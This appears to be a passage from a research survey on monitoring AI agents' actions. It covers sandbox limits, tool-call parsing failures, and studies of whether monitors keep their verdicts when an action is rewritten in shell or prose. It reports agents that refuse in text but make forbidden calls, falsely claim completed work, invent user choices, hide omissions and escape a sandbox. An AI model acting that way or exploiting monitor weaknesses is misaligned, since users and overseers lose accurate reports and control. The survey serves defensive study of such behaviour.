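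*AgentKernel* proposes a component that considers the agent's intent and the source of its inputs, then lists the system calls a tool may make. The kernel enforces that list while the tool runs. *AgenticOS* (2026) would remove the agent's access to general system calls and check each external effect against the declared task. Either design could stop a tool from doing more than the monitor approved, but the approval again depends on interpreting the agent's intent. If *AgentKernel*'s list allows a connection to the mail server, the kernel still can't distinguish the guest's address from the stranger's.

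### Effects on someone else's computer

A local sandbox also can't contain what happens after a request leaves the machine. *ShellVis* (2026), a tool for trying out shell scripts, can simulate a script's changes to files because it has a copy of the file system. It can't do the same for network requests, because nobody can predict in general how a remote computer will respond. If booking 4127 is in another company's database, the agent's computer only sends the request, and the cancellation happens on that company's server.

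*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that an AI agent's web browser sends to websites. Rules about clicks are nearly useless because the same spot on the screen can open an email on one page and delete it on another. But a click that changes something on a website has to send a request, and the request's address and parameters usually have a fixed meaning. For example, one request on the code-hosting site GitLab always adds a login key to the user's account. ceLLMate blocked the planted-instruction attacks in the WASP benchmark and increased response times by 7% to 15%.

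To interpret a request, ceLLMate needs the website's developers or another trusted party to supply a map describing what each request does. The map lets a rule check the request much as it would check a typed action, so the monitor doesn't have to guess what a string means. Meng and colleagues expect developers to publish these maps as they already publish other security settings, but that depends on many websites doing extra work.

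Codex also relies on a declaration. According to OpenAI, it always asks for approval before calling a connected service if the tool's developer has labelled the call destructive. This protects the user only if the developer labels calls honestly and correctly.

### The work of setting limits

Anthropic describes sandboxing as "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. It lists Docker and most database drivers among the tools that fail inside Claude Code's sandbox. On some versions of Linux, users must install extra packages and change a system security profile before the sandbox will start. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it by default.

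A central team can do much of this work once. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI requires a sandbox for its own use of Codex and manages one network policy. The policy allows expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. In OpenAI's illustration from internal use, most actions stayed inside the sandbox, so the limits don't seem to interfere with most coding. An individual developer has to find the right settings alone, and may turn the sandbox off instead.

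Even a well-configured sandbox can fail. *SideKernel* (2026) cites a case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many sandboxes share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose the whole computer. NVIDIA therefore recommends running agents in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

Exceptions to a sandbox bring back the problem of judging commands by their text. When a tool can't work in Claude Code's sandbox, the user can list a pattern for commands that should run outside it, and Claude Code matches that pattern against the command's text. An ordinary allow rule can also let a command run outside the sandbox. If a command fails inside and the agent asks to retry it outside, a matching allow rule approves the retry without a prompt. Many users have written broad allow rules for interpreters, and such a rule could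 let a script run with the user's full access. Anthropic provides a strict mode that disables these retries, but commands on the user's exception list still run outside the sandbox.

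## How often extraction fails on ordinary output

Once a command leaves the sandbox, a monitor has to judge it by its text, and it can't judge an action that it fails to extract. Suppose a monitor correctly extracts 95% of an agent's actions and catches 90% of the dangerous ones among them. If the actions it can't extract run anyway, its recall, the share of all dangerous actions that it stops, is

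0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

If the monitor blocks the actions it can't extract, its recall is

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 90.5%.

Blocking by default also blocks 5% of harmless actions, on top of any that the monitor misjudges. If 50 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, it stops two or three more dangerous actions and about 500 more harmless ones.

These figures are based on the assumption that extraction fails equally often on dangerous and harmless actions. If it failed on 20% of the dangerous ones, perhaps because they are often inside long scripts, recall would be 72% if the monitor lets unreadable actions run and 92% if it blocks them.

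A failed extraction isn't always dangerous. If the harness and the monitor share a parser, a call that fails to parse never runs, and the user only loses time. The 85.5% figure applies when the monitor can't interpret an action but another program, such as the shell, can. A parser can also return the wrong action without reporting an error, and blocking unreadable actions by default doesn't help in that case because nothing marks the action as unreadable.

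### A small failure rate over 100 steps

If extraction fails independently with probability p at each step, the chance of at least one failure in 100 steps is 1 − (1 − p)^100.

| Failure rate per step | Expected failures in 100 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 99.4% |
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% |

The last column assumes that steps fail independently, but the expected number of failures doesn't require that assumption. An average of one failure per 100 steps could mean one failure in every 100-step session, or one session in a hundred in which every step fails.

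Real failures cluster within runs. *WebFovea* (2026) describes a web agent that typed a stray formatting marker into the search filter of a data portal. The model eventually identified the problem in its reasoning but kept producing the marker until it had used up its 40 steps. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, ran a very small model eight times on one coding task. Seven runs failed within one or two turns, while the eighth produced 41 turns of repeated valid calls. The success rate is 85% if all the turns are pooled, but 34% if it is averaged over the runs. A published rate per step can therefore be a poor predictor of how many sessions will fail.

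### How often models write malformed calls

Even small models now usually write calls that software can parse. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), 99.1% of 33,136 outputs from Qwen3-1.7B contained a parseable call. Many of those calls were still invalid, for example because their arguments were wrong. The researchers filtered the data in ways that prevent an estimate of how many.

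The best evidence on coding agents comes from *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which collected 47,828 shell calls that Claude Code and Codex made on Windows during real work for six developers at one company. Of these, 426 ended in a Bash or Python parse error, and the model itself had written invalid text in 84 of those cases, or about 0.2% of all calls. Another 283 calls returned other parsing or quoting errors, but even if the model caused all of them, the total would stay below 1%. If each step independently had a 0.2% chance of invalid text, about one in six 100-step sessions would contain at least one such error.

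A monitor that uses a full shell parser should also be able to parse most ordinary commands, though parsing a command doesn't establish what it will do. Yang, Li and colleagues compared commands by their parsed structure and got a result for 99.98% of 32,259 Bash calls.

Failure rates are higher for very small models, and the failures can concentrate on one tool. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) tested models with fewer than 2 billion parameters and found that 588 of 658 failures (89%) occurred because the evaluator couldn't recover any JSON from the output. Under one setting, Qwen2.5-1.5B succeeded on all 20 prompts for each of three tools (calculations, creating tasks and email) but failed all 20 for weather because of formatting. A monitor tested mainly on the first three tools would seem to have no extraction problem.

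Larger models can have trouble with unfamiliar tools. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 repeatedly wrote calls in the wrong format, while every other model made almost none of these errors. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer (2026) tested ten hosted models with prompts designed to provoke mistakes. The models called invented tools 34 times when they wrote raw JSON and 3 times when the interface enforced a schema. Because of the prompts, these counts can't be used as everyday rates, but they show that the interface affects how often models call invented tools.

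Some malformed output still parses. In *WebFovea*'s records, 551 of 7,705 steps (7.2%) contained stray markers or markup around or inside the action. A cleaning step changed all 551 and left the rest alone, so the problem was easy to fix once someone noticed it. The model also sometimes wrote the rest of a task in one reply, including website results it had invented. In one case the agent submitted a final answer at the first step, before it had seen any data. The software now keeps only the first action in each reply.

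Counting malformed calls also misses cases where the model should have called a tool but made no call. *When Agents Fail to Act* (2026) examined a sample of cases in which smaller models failed to start using a tool. In about 68% of them the model answered in prose instead of making a call, and in about 32% it made a malformed call.

### The same model under different serving software

A missing tool call may be caused by the serving software rather than the model. This software uses a chat template to turn the conversation and the list of tools into a prompt in the format the model learned in training, then parses the model's output for tool calls. If the parser expects a different format from the one the model writes, the server can report that the model made no call when it did.

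*Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (Wang and Sang, 2026) tested this with Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 200 cases from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. With the template and parser recommended for the wider model family, the server found no calls and reported no errors, although 166 of the 200 responses contained a call in JSON. Replacing only the template or only the parser still gave zero parsed calls, but replacing both gave 196. On simple Python functions, the official score rose from 0 to 0.96 with the same model weights.

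The parser never rejected a call written in the format it was configured for, so it wasn't faulty. The server missed at most 2 calls per 100 outputs from Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, whose format matched the parser's. A matching configuration seems to remove most of these failures, but an operator who gets zero calls and no error message may not realise that anything is wrong.

Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models, built the K2 Vendor Verifier to detect such differences between hosting companies. The test measures whether a host's copy of the model calls tools in the same cases as Moonshot's own, and whether the arguments fit the schema. According to the company's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, differences between its official service and other hosts were widespread.

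vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* gives a detailed example. Across 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service returned 1,286 tool calls, all of which fitted their schemas. The same model on vLLM at first returned 248 calls, of which 218 were valid. The error rate among the calls that vLLM recognised was therefore only 12%, but about 1,000 expected calls were missing entirely.

There were three causes. vLLM dropped a setting that tells the template to begin the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into lists, which the template printed into the prompt as stray characters. And vLLM's parser required call identifiers like `functions.search:2`, and discarded the whole call if the model wrote `search:2`. Only the third is strictly an extraction failure, because the first two changed the prompt and so changed what the model wrote.

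After the fixes, vLLM returned about as many calls as Moonshot's service, but only about three quarters of vLLM's calls were valid. The model sometimes called tools that weren't in the current request. Moonshot's service prevents this with constrained decoding, so its perfect score reflects the whole service and not just the model.

More recent models have similar problems when their serving software is new. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling Probe Snapshot for Dynamo 1.2* (2026) reports short tests of its serving software in June 2026. The table shows results for five of the seven models tested.

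| Model | Failed tests, release version | Attributed to serving software or timeouts | Failed tests, newer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22 of 36 | 21 | 2 of 36 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 14 of 48 | 2 | 14 of 48 |
| MiniMax 2.7 | 8 of 46 | 2 | 4 of 46 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 48 | 2 | 2 of 46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 of 46 | 0 | 0 of 46 |

The tests deliberately include awkward cases, so the failure rates would probably be lower in ordinary use. Gemma failed only twice, but the failures are worrying because the server returned a structured call with an SQL query cut off at text that resembled one of the parser's own markers. In the hotel example, a query to delete booking 4127 could lose the condition that limits it to one booking. A monitor that receives the shortened query could still block it, but one that reads the model's original output would approve a different query from the one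 that runs.

Serving programs also handle requests that include tools differently. Tang and Zheng found that Ollama rejected such requests for the small models Phi-3 and Gemma-3, while llama.cpp ran the same weights. By default, vLLM rejected the request and SGLang returned the call as ordinary text. If a harness finds the call in that text and runs it, a monitor that checks only structured calls misses the action. Tang and Zheng's harness recorded Ollama's rejections as ordinary replies without a call, so the models appeared in its log to have chosen not to act.

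Users who rent a model often don't choose the software that serves it. *Provider Variance* (Clark, 2025) explains that hosts running the same weights should in theory give the same results, but differ in practice because serving a model is complicated. The article introduced a feature of OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many hosts. In March 2026, OpenRouter reported that a new method of choosing hosts had cut tool-call error rates by 88% for the model GLM-5 and 80% for GLM-4.7. These are the company's own figures for a few days of traffic, and a relative drop doesn't show how common the errors were. But because changing the host reduced errors so much, most of them probably didn't come from the model.

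### Commands that change after the monitor's check

Even a correctly extracted command can differ from the one that runs if a program alters it on its way to the shell. Yang, Li and colleagues replayed the recorded calls without executing them and compared what the agent had sent with what each receiving program got. They found that 1,199 calls (2.5%) had changed, all of them among the 11,982 that contained features such as embedded code, backslashes, quotation marks or very long text.

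Many changes to the agent's text caused no error. In one group of Bash calls, a program between the agent and the shell had merged pairs of backslashes, and 81% of those calls ran the wrong action with no reported error. Changes made after the agent wrote its text also caused 306 of the 426 parse errors, but the agent received each of the 306 as an error in its own text.

Harnesses changed commands mostly on Windows. On Linux, harnesses that passed the command straight to the shell as an argument changed none of the more than 160,000 calls tested, although some that processed the text first did change commands. The failures also weren't independent. The average session had 60 vulnerable calls, so if each call had failed independently 10% of the time, nearly every session of that length would have been affected. Only 65 of the 199 sessions with such calls were affected, partly because sessions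 differed in length and in the shell they used.

### What maths grading shows about extraction

Programs that grade maths tests have a simpler version of the extraction problem, and researchers have measured the programs' errors closely. A model writes out its working, and the program has to find the final answer, convert it to a standard form and compare it with the correct one.

Early graders mostly used regular expressions to extract answers. *xFinder* (2024) instead trained language models to do this. Its smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, extracted about 97% of answers correctly, and a model 16 times larger was at most half a percentage point more accurate.

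Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) measured the effect of weak extraction on a public ranking. The old grader required every answer to come after a fixed sentence, so it rejected correct answers that a model had introduced in other words. It also didn't accept 0.333333 for 1/3, and it reduced the equation of a plane to the number 0 without raising an error.

Hugging Face re-graded 3,751 models on 1,324 problems with a better parser. The average model gained 61 correct answers, or 4.66 percentage points. DeepSeek models almost tripled their scores, because they usually boxed their final answers and the old grader couldn't extract answers in that format. The old grader's average error was small even though it failed almost completely on one model family's answer format.

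Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three rule-based graders on answers from a strong reasoning model. GPT-4o labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and its labels closely matched human annotators' labels on a sample of 1,000. The table shows the share of correct answers that each grader accepted.

| Grader | MATH | Skywork-OR1, harder maths | WebInstruct-Verified, general science |
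|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 88% | 47% |

At least 98% of the answers these graders accepted were correct. Almost all their errors were rejections of correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 45° where the answer key had π/4. They also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers. Having a language model recheck the rejected maths answers raised the share accepted by about 3 percentage points, and over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

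The kind of error a monitor makes depends on what it does by default with actions it can't read. A grader that can't interpret an answer marks it wrong, which is like blocking an unreadable action. A monitor with that default would mostly make the same kind of error, stopping harmless actions written in an unusual way. If it let unreadable actions run instead, the same extraction failures would let dangerous actions through.

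The parallel is limited because an answer is usually one short value, while an action has an operation, a target and arguments. If a monitor extracted each part correctly 97% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole action right only 91% of the time. In the hotel example, extracting "4127" is of little use if the monitor mistakes a cancellation for a change of date. A grader also has the correct answer to compare with, but a monitor has no reference copy of the action.

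Unlike maths answers, typed calls have a fixed format that developers train models to use. The maths results are therefore probably a better guide to monitors that extract actions from prose than to those that receive structured calls.

### What blocking by default costs the agent

An agent can retry a failed action, whereas a grader marks an answer only once. How much blocking unreadable actions disrupts an agent's work therefore depends on whether the agent recovers.

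*Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) scored the same tasks in two ways, once with the harness rejecting calls that broke the schema and once with it running the action the model evidently intended. The largest difference came when the researchers merged the available tools into one. Models often kept calling the original tools by name, and Qwen3-30B-A3B's success rate was 69 percentage points lower when the harness rejected these calls. But in another arrangement, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points better when the harness rejected invalid calls and let it retry. Running an invalid call can help the agent, but the harness must guess what the agent meant, and the monitor must then check that guess instead of the original text.

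The wording and position of the error message also affect recovery. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026), five of six open models repeated a failed tool call in at most 37% of cases when a temporary error appeared only in the tool's output, although repeating the call was the right response. Woo and colleagues then kept the failed call in the conversation and added a new message that described the failure and explained what to do next. On a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. An agent whose unreadable action has been blocked needs the same information about what to change, although the study tested tool failures rather than blocks by a monitor.

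## Whether an agent's words match its actions

A monitor could read every word an agent writes and still be wrong about what the agent does, because the words may not match the actions. An agent can refuse a request but carry it out anyway, report work it never did, or describe its actions misleadingly. In the hotel example, the agent might write "I can't cancel that booking" while calling `cancel_booking` with 4127. It might also say it cancelled the booking when it hadn't, or cancel the booking and tell the guest that it has "updated" the reservation.

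### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) measured how often models do this. They gave six models mock tools from six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computing infrastructure. Most of the requests were attempts to make the model retrieve data it shouldn't, for example by impersonating a senior official or inventing an emergency. The final data set has 17,420 runs, of which 3,887 were controls with legitimate requests.

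Cartagena and Teixeira scored words and actions separately. They counted a run as a refusal if regular expressions found refusal language in the model's final message and the message contained none of the personal data planted in the tools. Because the tool calls were typed, they used fixed rules to check whether the model had made a forbidden call. These rules wrongly flagged 3.8% of the legitimate runs.

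Each request ran with three versions of the developer's instructions. One was neutral, one told the model to verify that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and one told it to always call the relevant tools first. The table gives results for the last two, as shares of the adversarial runs.

| Model | Safety instructions: forbidden call | Forbidden call and text refusal | Tool-encouraging instructions: forbidden call | Forbidden call and text refusal |
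|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 1% | 26% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 7% | 84% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% | 5% | 76% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62% | 7% | 50% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36% | 6% | 75% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 40% | 4% | 85% | 8% |

Even with the safety instructions, the model refused in its text but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the adversarial runs in that condition. With the tool-encouraging instructions, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79.3%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7.2% of Claude's. A monitor that took these refusals to mean no forbidden call had been made would have been wrong about GPT-5.2 about four times out of five. Most forbidden calls, though, came with no refusal in the text.

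Newer models have replaced both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so these percentages don't describe current products. They don't describe ordinary use either, because most of the prompts were adversarial. The definition of a forbidden call was also broad. In four of the six fields, any call to a tool that held sensitive data counted, whatever data the model requested, and the mock tools returned all the data they held.

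Timing is a more serious problem, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the first message after all the tool calls had finished. Some of the 219 cases may therefore be models that looked at the data and then declined to share it. A hotel agent that looks up booking 4127, finds that it belongs to someone else and refuses to cancel it has behaved well. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility but argue that the query is itself the violation. That is reasonable for patient records, which the model had no permission to open, but "the text says no and the call says yes" is still too simple a description of any case in which the model decided to refuse after seeing the data.

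The refusal detector, which used regular expressions, seems to have worked. On a subset of runs, it agreed with a language-model judge 97.1% of the time, and in 135 of the 140 disagreements, only the judge detected a refusal. If the judge was right about those, 219 is probably an undercount. The effect on the 79.3% is less clear, because it depends on how many of the missed refusals came with a forbidden call. The judge was GPT-5.2, one of the models under test, but the check still suggests that simple patterns could recognize a refusal nearly as well as a language model could. Even so, recognizing a refusal didn't reveal what the agent had done.

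*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026), a later study, avoids two of these weaknesses. It gave seven small open models a tool for fetching a web page and harmful requests without jailbreak wording. In 33.6% of the cases where a model called the tool, it also refused in the same turn, so the refusal wasn't a reaction to the page's contents. The rate ranged from zero to 47% across models. However, fetching a page is a mild action, and the 33.6% is a share of calls, not of refusals, so it can't be compared directly with the 79.3%.

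Nawal and colleagues also trained the models on 80 written refusals that involved no tools. In three models, the rate of tool calls on harmful requests then fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, while tool use on harmless requests stayed normal. The other four lost some or all of their normal tool use. Training a model on written refusals can therefore change how it acts, but not reliably.

A refusal in an ordinary chat test is even weaker evidence of how an agent will act. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open models matched requests with and without tools. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools. The requests in the tool version also named the tools to use, so the difference in wording may explain part of the gap.

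### Reporting work that never happened

In April 2025 the research organization Transluce investigated a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 that claimed to have taken actions it never took. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful during training. It reported reducing these claims by rewarding honest admissions of failure on impossible tasks.

Later models still overclaim what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a payments program before release or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once, so the task was feasible. A file counted as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in a tool's output, yet agents missed at least one file in 68% of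 1,140 runs. The table shows what five of the models then told the user.

| Model | Reviews that missed a file | Of these: claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
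| All twelve models | 68% | 53% | 28% | 20% |

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. But Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to be demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behavior, so the rates can't be generalized to all agent work.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found false claims of success in 616 of 9,876 simulated customer-service runs, or about 6%. Runs with such claims made up nearly half of all failures in the airline and retail tasks. For example, one agent told a customer that a $686 refund had been processed when the database had no record of it. Language-model judges tended to rate runs as more complete when the closing message sounded confident, regardless of the outcome. The best-scoring judge didn't receive the closing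 message, and it still performed poorly.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* covers thousands of real coding sessions. A language model judged the sessions, and a second model checked its most serious findings. They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public data set and 0.1% of Transluce's own. These figures leave out milder cases, so they should be lower than the other figures.

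In one of the severe cases, a tool for asking the user questions broke and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent claimed that the user had made a specific choice. It then saved these choices in a file that other agents were meant to treat as settled. A monitor that relied on the file to determine what the user had authorized would have approved actions that nobody had asked for. LeanGuard's journal of earlier actions avoids this problem because LeanGuard, not the agent, writes it.

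The harness can prevent some false reports. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that after a tool failed, agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response was clearly marked as a failure, agents mostly reported it honestly.

Developers can also train a model to admit when it has broken instructions or taken shortcuts, as OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports that a version of GPT-5 trained this way hallucinated in about 42% of the cases in one group of tests, confessing in 39% and not confessing in about 3%. In another 11%, it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't occurred, so roughly one in five confessions was false. These tests mostly measured invented facts rather than invented actions. A model also can't confess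 to something it doesn't recognize as wrong.

### Describing real work misleadingly

A monitor can check a claim such as "I opened every file" against the harness's log. Misleading accounts of real work are harder to detect because each sentence may be true. In one case from *AgentDecept* (2026), a user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add some items on Spotify and remove others. The agent made the additions but abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It then marked the task complete and reported only the additions. To find the omission, a monitor would have to compare the report with both the original request and the log.

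In a borderline example from Transluce, an agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The agent had added the link to the code and the code had deployed successfully, so the claim was probably true. But the agent had verified other items on the same list, which made this one look verified too.

An agent's text can hide what is in its tool calls. In several of GPT-5.2's runs, Cartagena and Teixeira found that the text showed "[REDACTED]" in place of personal details, while the tool calls' arguments contained the real values. Someone reading the text would conclude that the model had protected the data. The order of events can explain a mismatch when a model looks at data and then refuses, but it can't explain this one, because the sensitive values were in the call itself.

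Anthropic has also described simulated deployments in which agents altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. Newer models aren't always more honest. Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, and more willing to follow instructions to assert claims it knows to be false.

### What prose can reveal about purpose

The agent's prose is still useful because the same action can serve different purposes. Suppose the hotel's agent calls `cancel_booking` with 4127 for the guest who asked to arrive later. If it wrote "the guest wants to cancel", it misunderstood the request. If it wrote "cancelling and rebooking is quicker than changing the date", it understood the request but chose a risky method that the guest didn't approve.

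The best evidence of what an agent is doing is usually the reasoning it writes before it acts, not its final reply. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives the example of a model that plans to trick a user into granting it full control of a computer. The request for access might look routine even though the reasoning states the plan. A monitor can rely on this reasoning only if the model needs to reason to carry out the harmful action and does so in text the monitor can understand. The reasoning doesn't have to fully explain how the model reached its decision. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that irrelevant or missing steps do little harm if the dangerous part is still there.

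A model's reasoning can also help a monitor tell a lie from a mistake. Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini to carry out tasks beyond its abilities, such as working through a program exactly as written. They report that when the model falsely claimed to have done so, its reasoning often showed that the deception was intentional.

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that monitors did much worse when they saw only a model's actions than when they also saw its reasoning. In the examples it analyzes, however, the models were small and the "action" was a written answer to a question. A tool call with named fields might give a monitor more information. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, so a model that writes only a line or two before acting may reveal little.

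A model's written reasoning shows what it has understood more reliably than what it will do next. In one run by Cartagena and Teixeira, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly identified a request as a jailbreak attempt and wrote that it should respect the access controls. It then tried to read four production passwords and keys, reasoning that the access controls would stop it if the user lacked permission. They did, but only because Cartagena and Teixeira had turned enforcement on for that run. A keyword classifier labeled 222 of Claude's 254 runs with forbidden calls as cases of this kind, where the model recognizes a risk and acts anyway. Nobody had checked the classifier's accuracy, so the exact share is uncertain.

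A monitor should therefore give more weight to prose that counts against an action than to prose that supports it. If an agent writes that it plans to deceive the user, the monitor has good reason to block the action. But a claim that the user has agreed is little reason to allow it, because the agent could write the same sentence if the user hadn't. Withholding the prose from the monitor, as auto mode does, prevents the agent from persuading it but also hides any admission of a harmful purpose. To catch such admissions without allowing persuasion, a developer could add a second monitor that reads the prose and can block actions but not approve them.

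## Whether a verdict survives rewriting and disguise

A monitor that ignores an agent's explanations still has to read its actions, and an agent can write the same action in many ways. Developers often test monitors on JSON calls, while coding agents do much of their work in shell commands and scripts. If a monitor's verdict depends on how an action is written, its test scores may poorly predict how well it will work in use.

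### One action, rewritten

Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested this with recorded agent steps from TS-Bench, which *ToolSafe* (2026) introduced. Each step contains the user's request, the conversation so far and the agent's next action, written as a thought, a tool name and JSON arguments. A label marks the action as dangerous or harmless. The main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, of which 352 were dangerous, and 718 from AgentHarm, of which 512 were dangerous.

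The Python, shell and prose versions changed only the action. In the Python and shell versions, the agent calls a general tool that runs code and passes it the original call as a string. In shell, the hotel cancellation would become a call to `execute_bash` with the command `cancel-booking --booking-id 4127`. The prose version replaced the tool name and arguments with a single sentence. Another version kept the JSON but removed the thought, which is the agent's rationale.

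An ordinary program wrote the Python and shell versions of the tool calls, then parsed each version back into a tool and its arguments. Every result matched the original call exactly, so the original labels still applied.

A verdict can also change by chance, because hosted models sometimes answer the same input differently. Demirkiran and Ernstberger measured this with two placebos. One added a space to the end of the action. The other left the action unchanged but added the code-running tool to the list of available tools, as the Python and shell versions also did. Adding the tool alone raised one model's detection rate on AgentDojo by 3.7 percentage points, a change easily mistaken for an effect of the rewriting.

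The prose was harder to check. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the sentences, and each had to include every argument value word for word and leave out the tool's name. Another Gemini model recovered the exact call from 1,745 of 1,921 sentences. A Claude model then reviewed the 185 cases in which a model had failed to recover the call and accepted 183 of them, but no person repeated that review.

### Which monitors changed their verdicts

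The results cover eleven monitors, including Gemini a second time without the user's request. The table shows the changes in percentage points for eight of them on AgentDojo.

| Monitor | False-positive rate, original | Change in Python | Change in shell | Change in detection rate, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
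| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |

Gemini's verdict on each AgentDojo step was the same in all three forms. Its largest change in error rate was on AgentHarm, where the shell form raised its false-positive rate by 3.4 percentage points. No error rate for Claude, the other frontier model, changed by more than that.

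Four of the five specialised monitors did much worse. TS-Guard's false-positive rate rose from 7.8% to 29% in the shell form. Of 868 harmless actions, it blocked 196 that it had allowed before. On another 4,826 steps from what Demirkiran and Ernstberger call TS-Guard's home benchmark, the rate rose by 38 percentage points.

These monitors mostly became more likely to block, so plain rewriting didn't help dangerous actions get past them, but they also became worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. In the shell form, Safiron blocked about 66% of dangerous actions and 63% of harmless ones, so its verdict barely separated the two. TS-Guard's balanced accuracy (the average of the share of dangerous actions blocked and the share of harmless ones allowed) fell from 90% to 83%.

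On AgentHarm, the false-positive rate of one small open model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, instead fell by 5.8 points in the shell form. The model still caught about as many dangerous actions, so the rewriting made it slightly more accurate on this set, although Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe it as more permissive.

StepGuard, which has 4 billion parameters, shows that a small specialised monitor can be stable. *StepGuard* (2026) reports 95.7% accuracy on the AgentDojo steps, compared with 93.9% for GPT-5.4. The monitor's training data included different actions in the same context, which may have taught it to attend to what the action does. It also receives a parsed record instead of the agent's text, but so do three of the monitors whose verdicts changed, so that alone can't explain its stability. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say they can't identify which property matters from only five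 specialised monitors.

Prose had the smallest effect on the seven monitors that read text. For each of them, the share of verdicts that changed was within three percentage points of the placebo's share. The other four monitors, including StepGuard, accept only parsed records, so a harness using one of them would need a separate rule for prose.

The prose test was also fairly easy, because each sentence contained every value exactly. An agent could write "I'll sort out the Tuesday booking" instead of "I'll cancel booking 4127", but the test only included sentences of the second kind. Similarly, each code form had one tidy style, with a single call and its values written out, whereas real scripts contain loops, variables and calls to other files. Gemini and Claude's success on this limited test therefore doesn't show that they can read every program an agent writes.

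AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron are meant for whole runs or plans, and they were already weak on single steps before any rewriting. Their results show instability on single steps but don't measure how they would perform on whole runs or plans.

### What removing the rationale did

Removing the agent's thought affected most monitors that normally receive it, but in different directions. On AgentDojo, Claude's false-positive rate fell by 3.2 points and its detection did not get worse. The thought in those steps often repeats the outsider's planted instruction, which can make a harmless action look suspicious. Without the thought, Llama, Nemotron and AgentDoG blocked harmless actions more often, by 3.6, 5.0 and 11.9 points respectively, apparently because they had been using it as evidence that the action was innocent.

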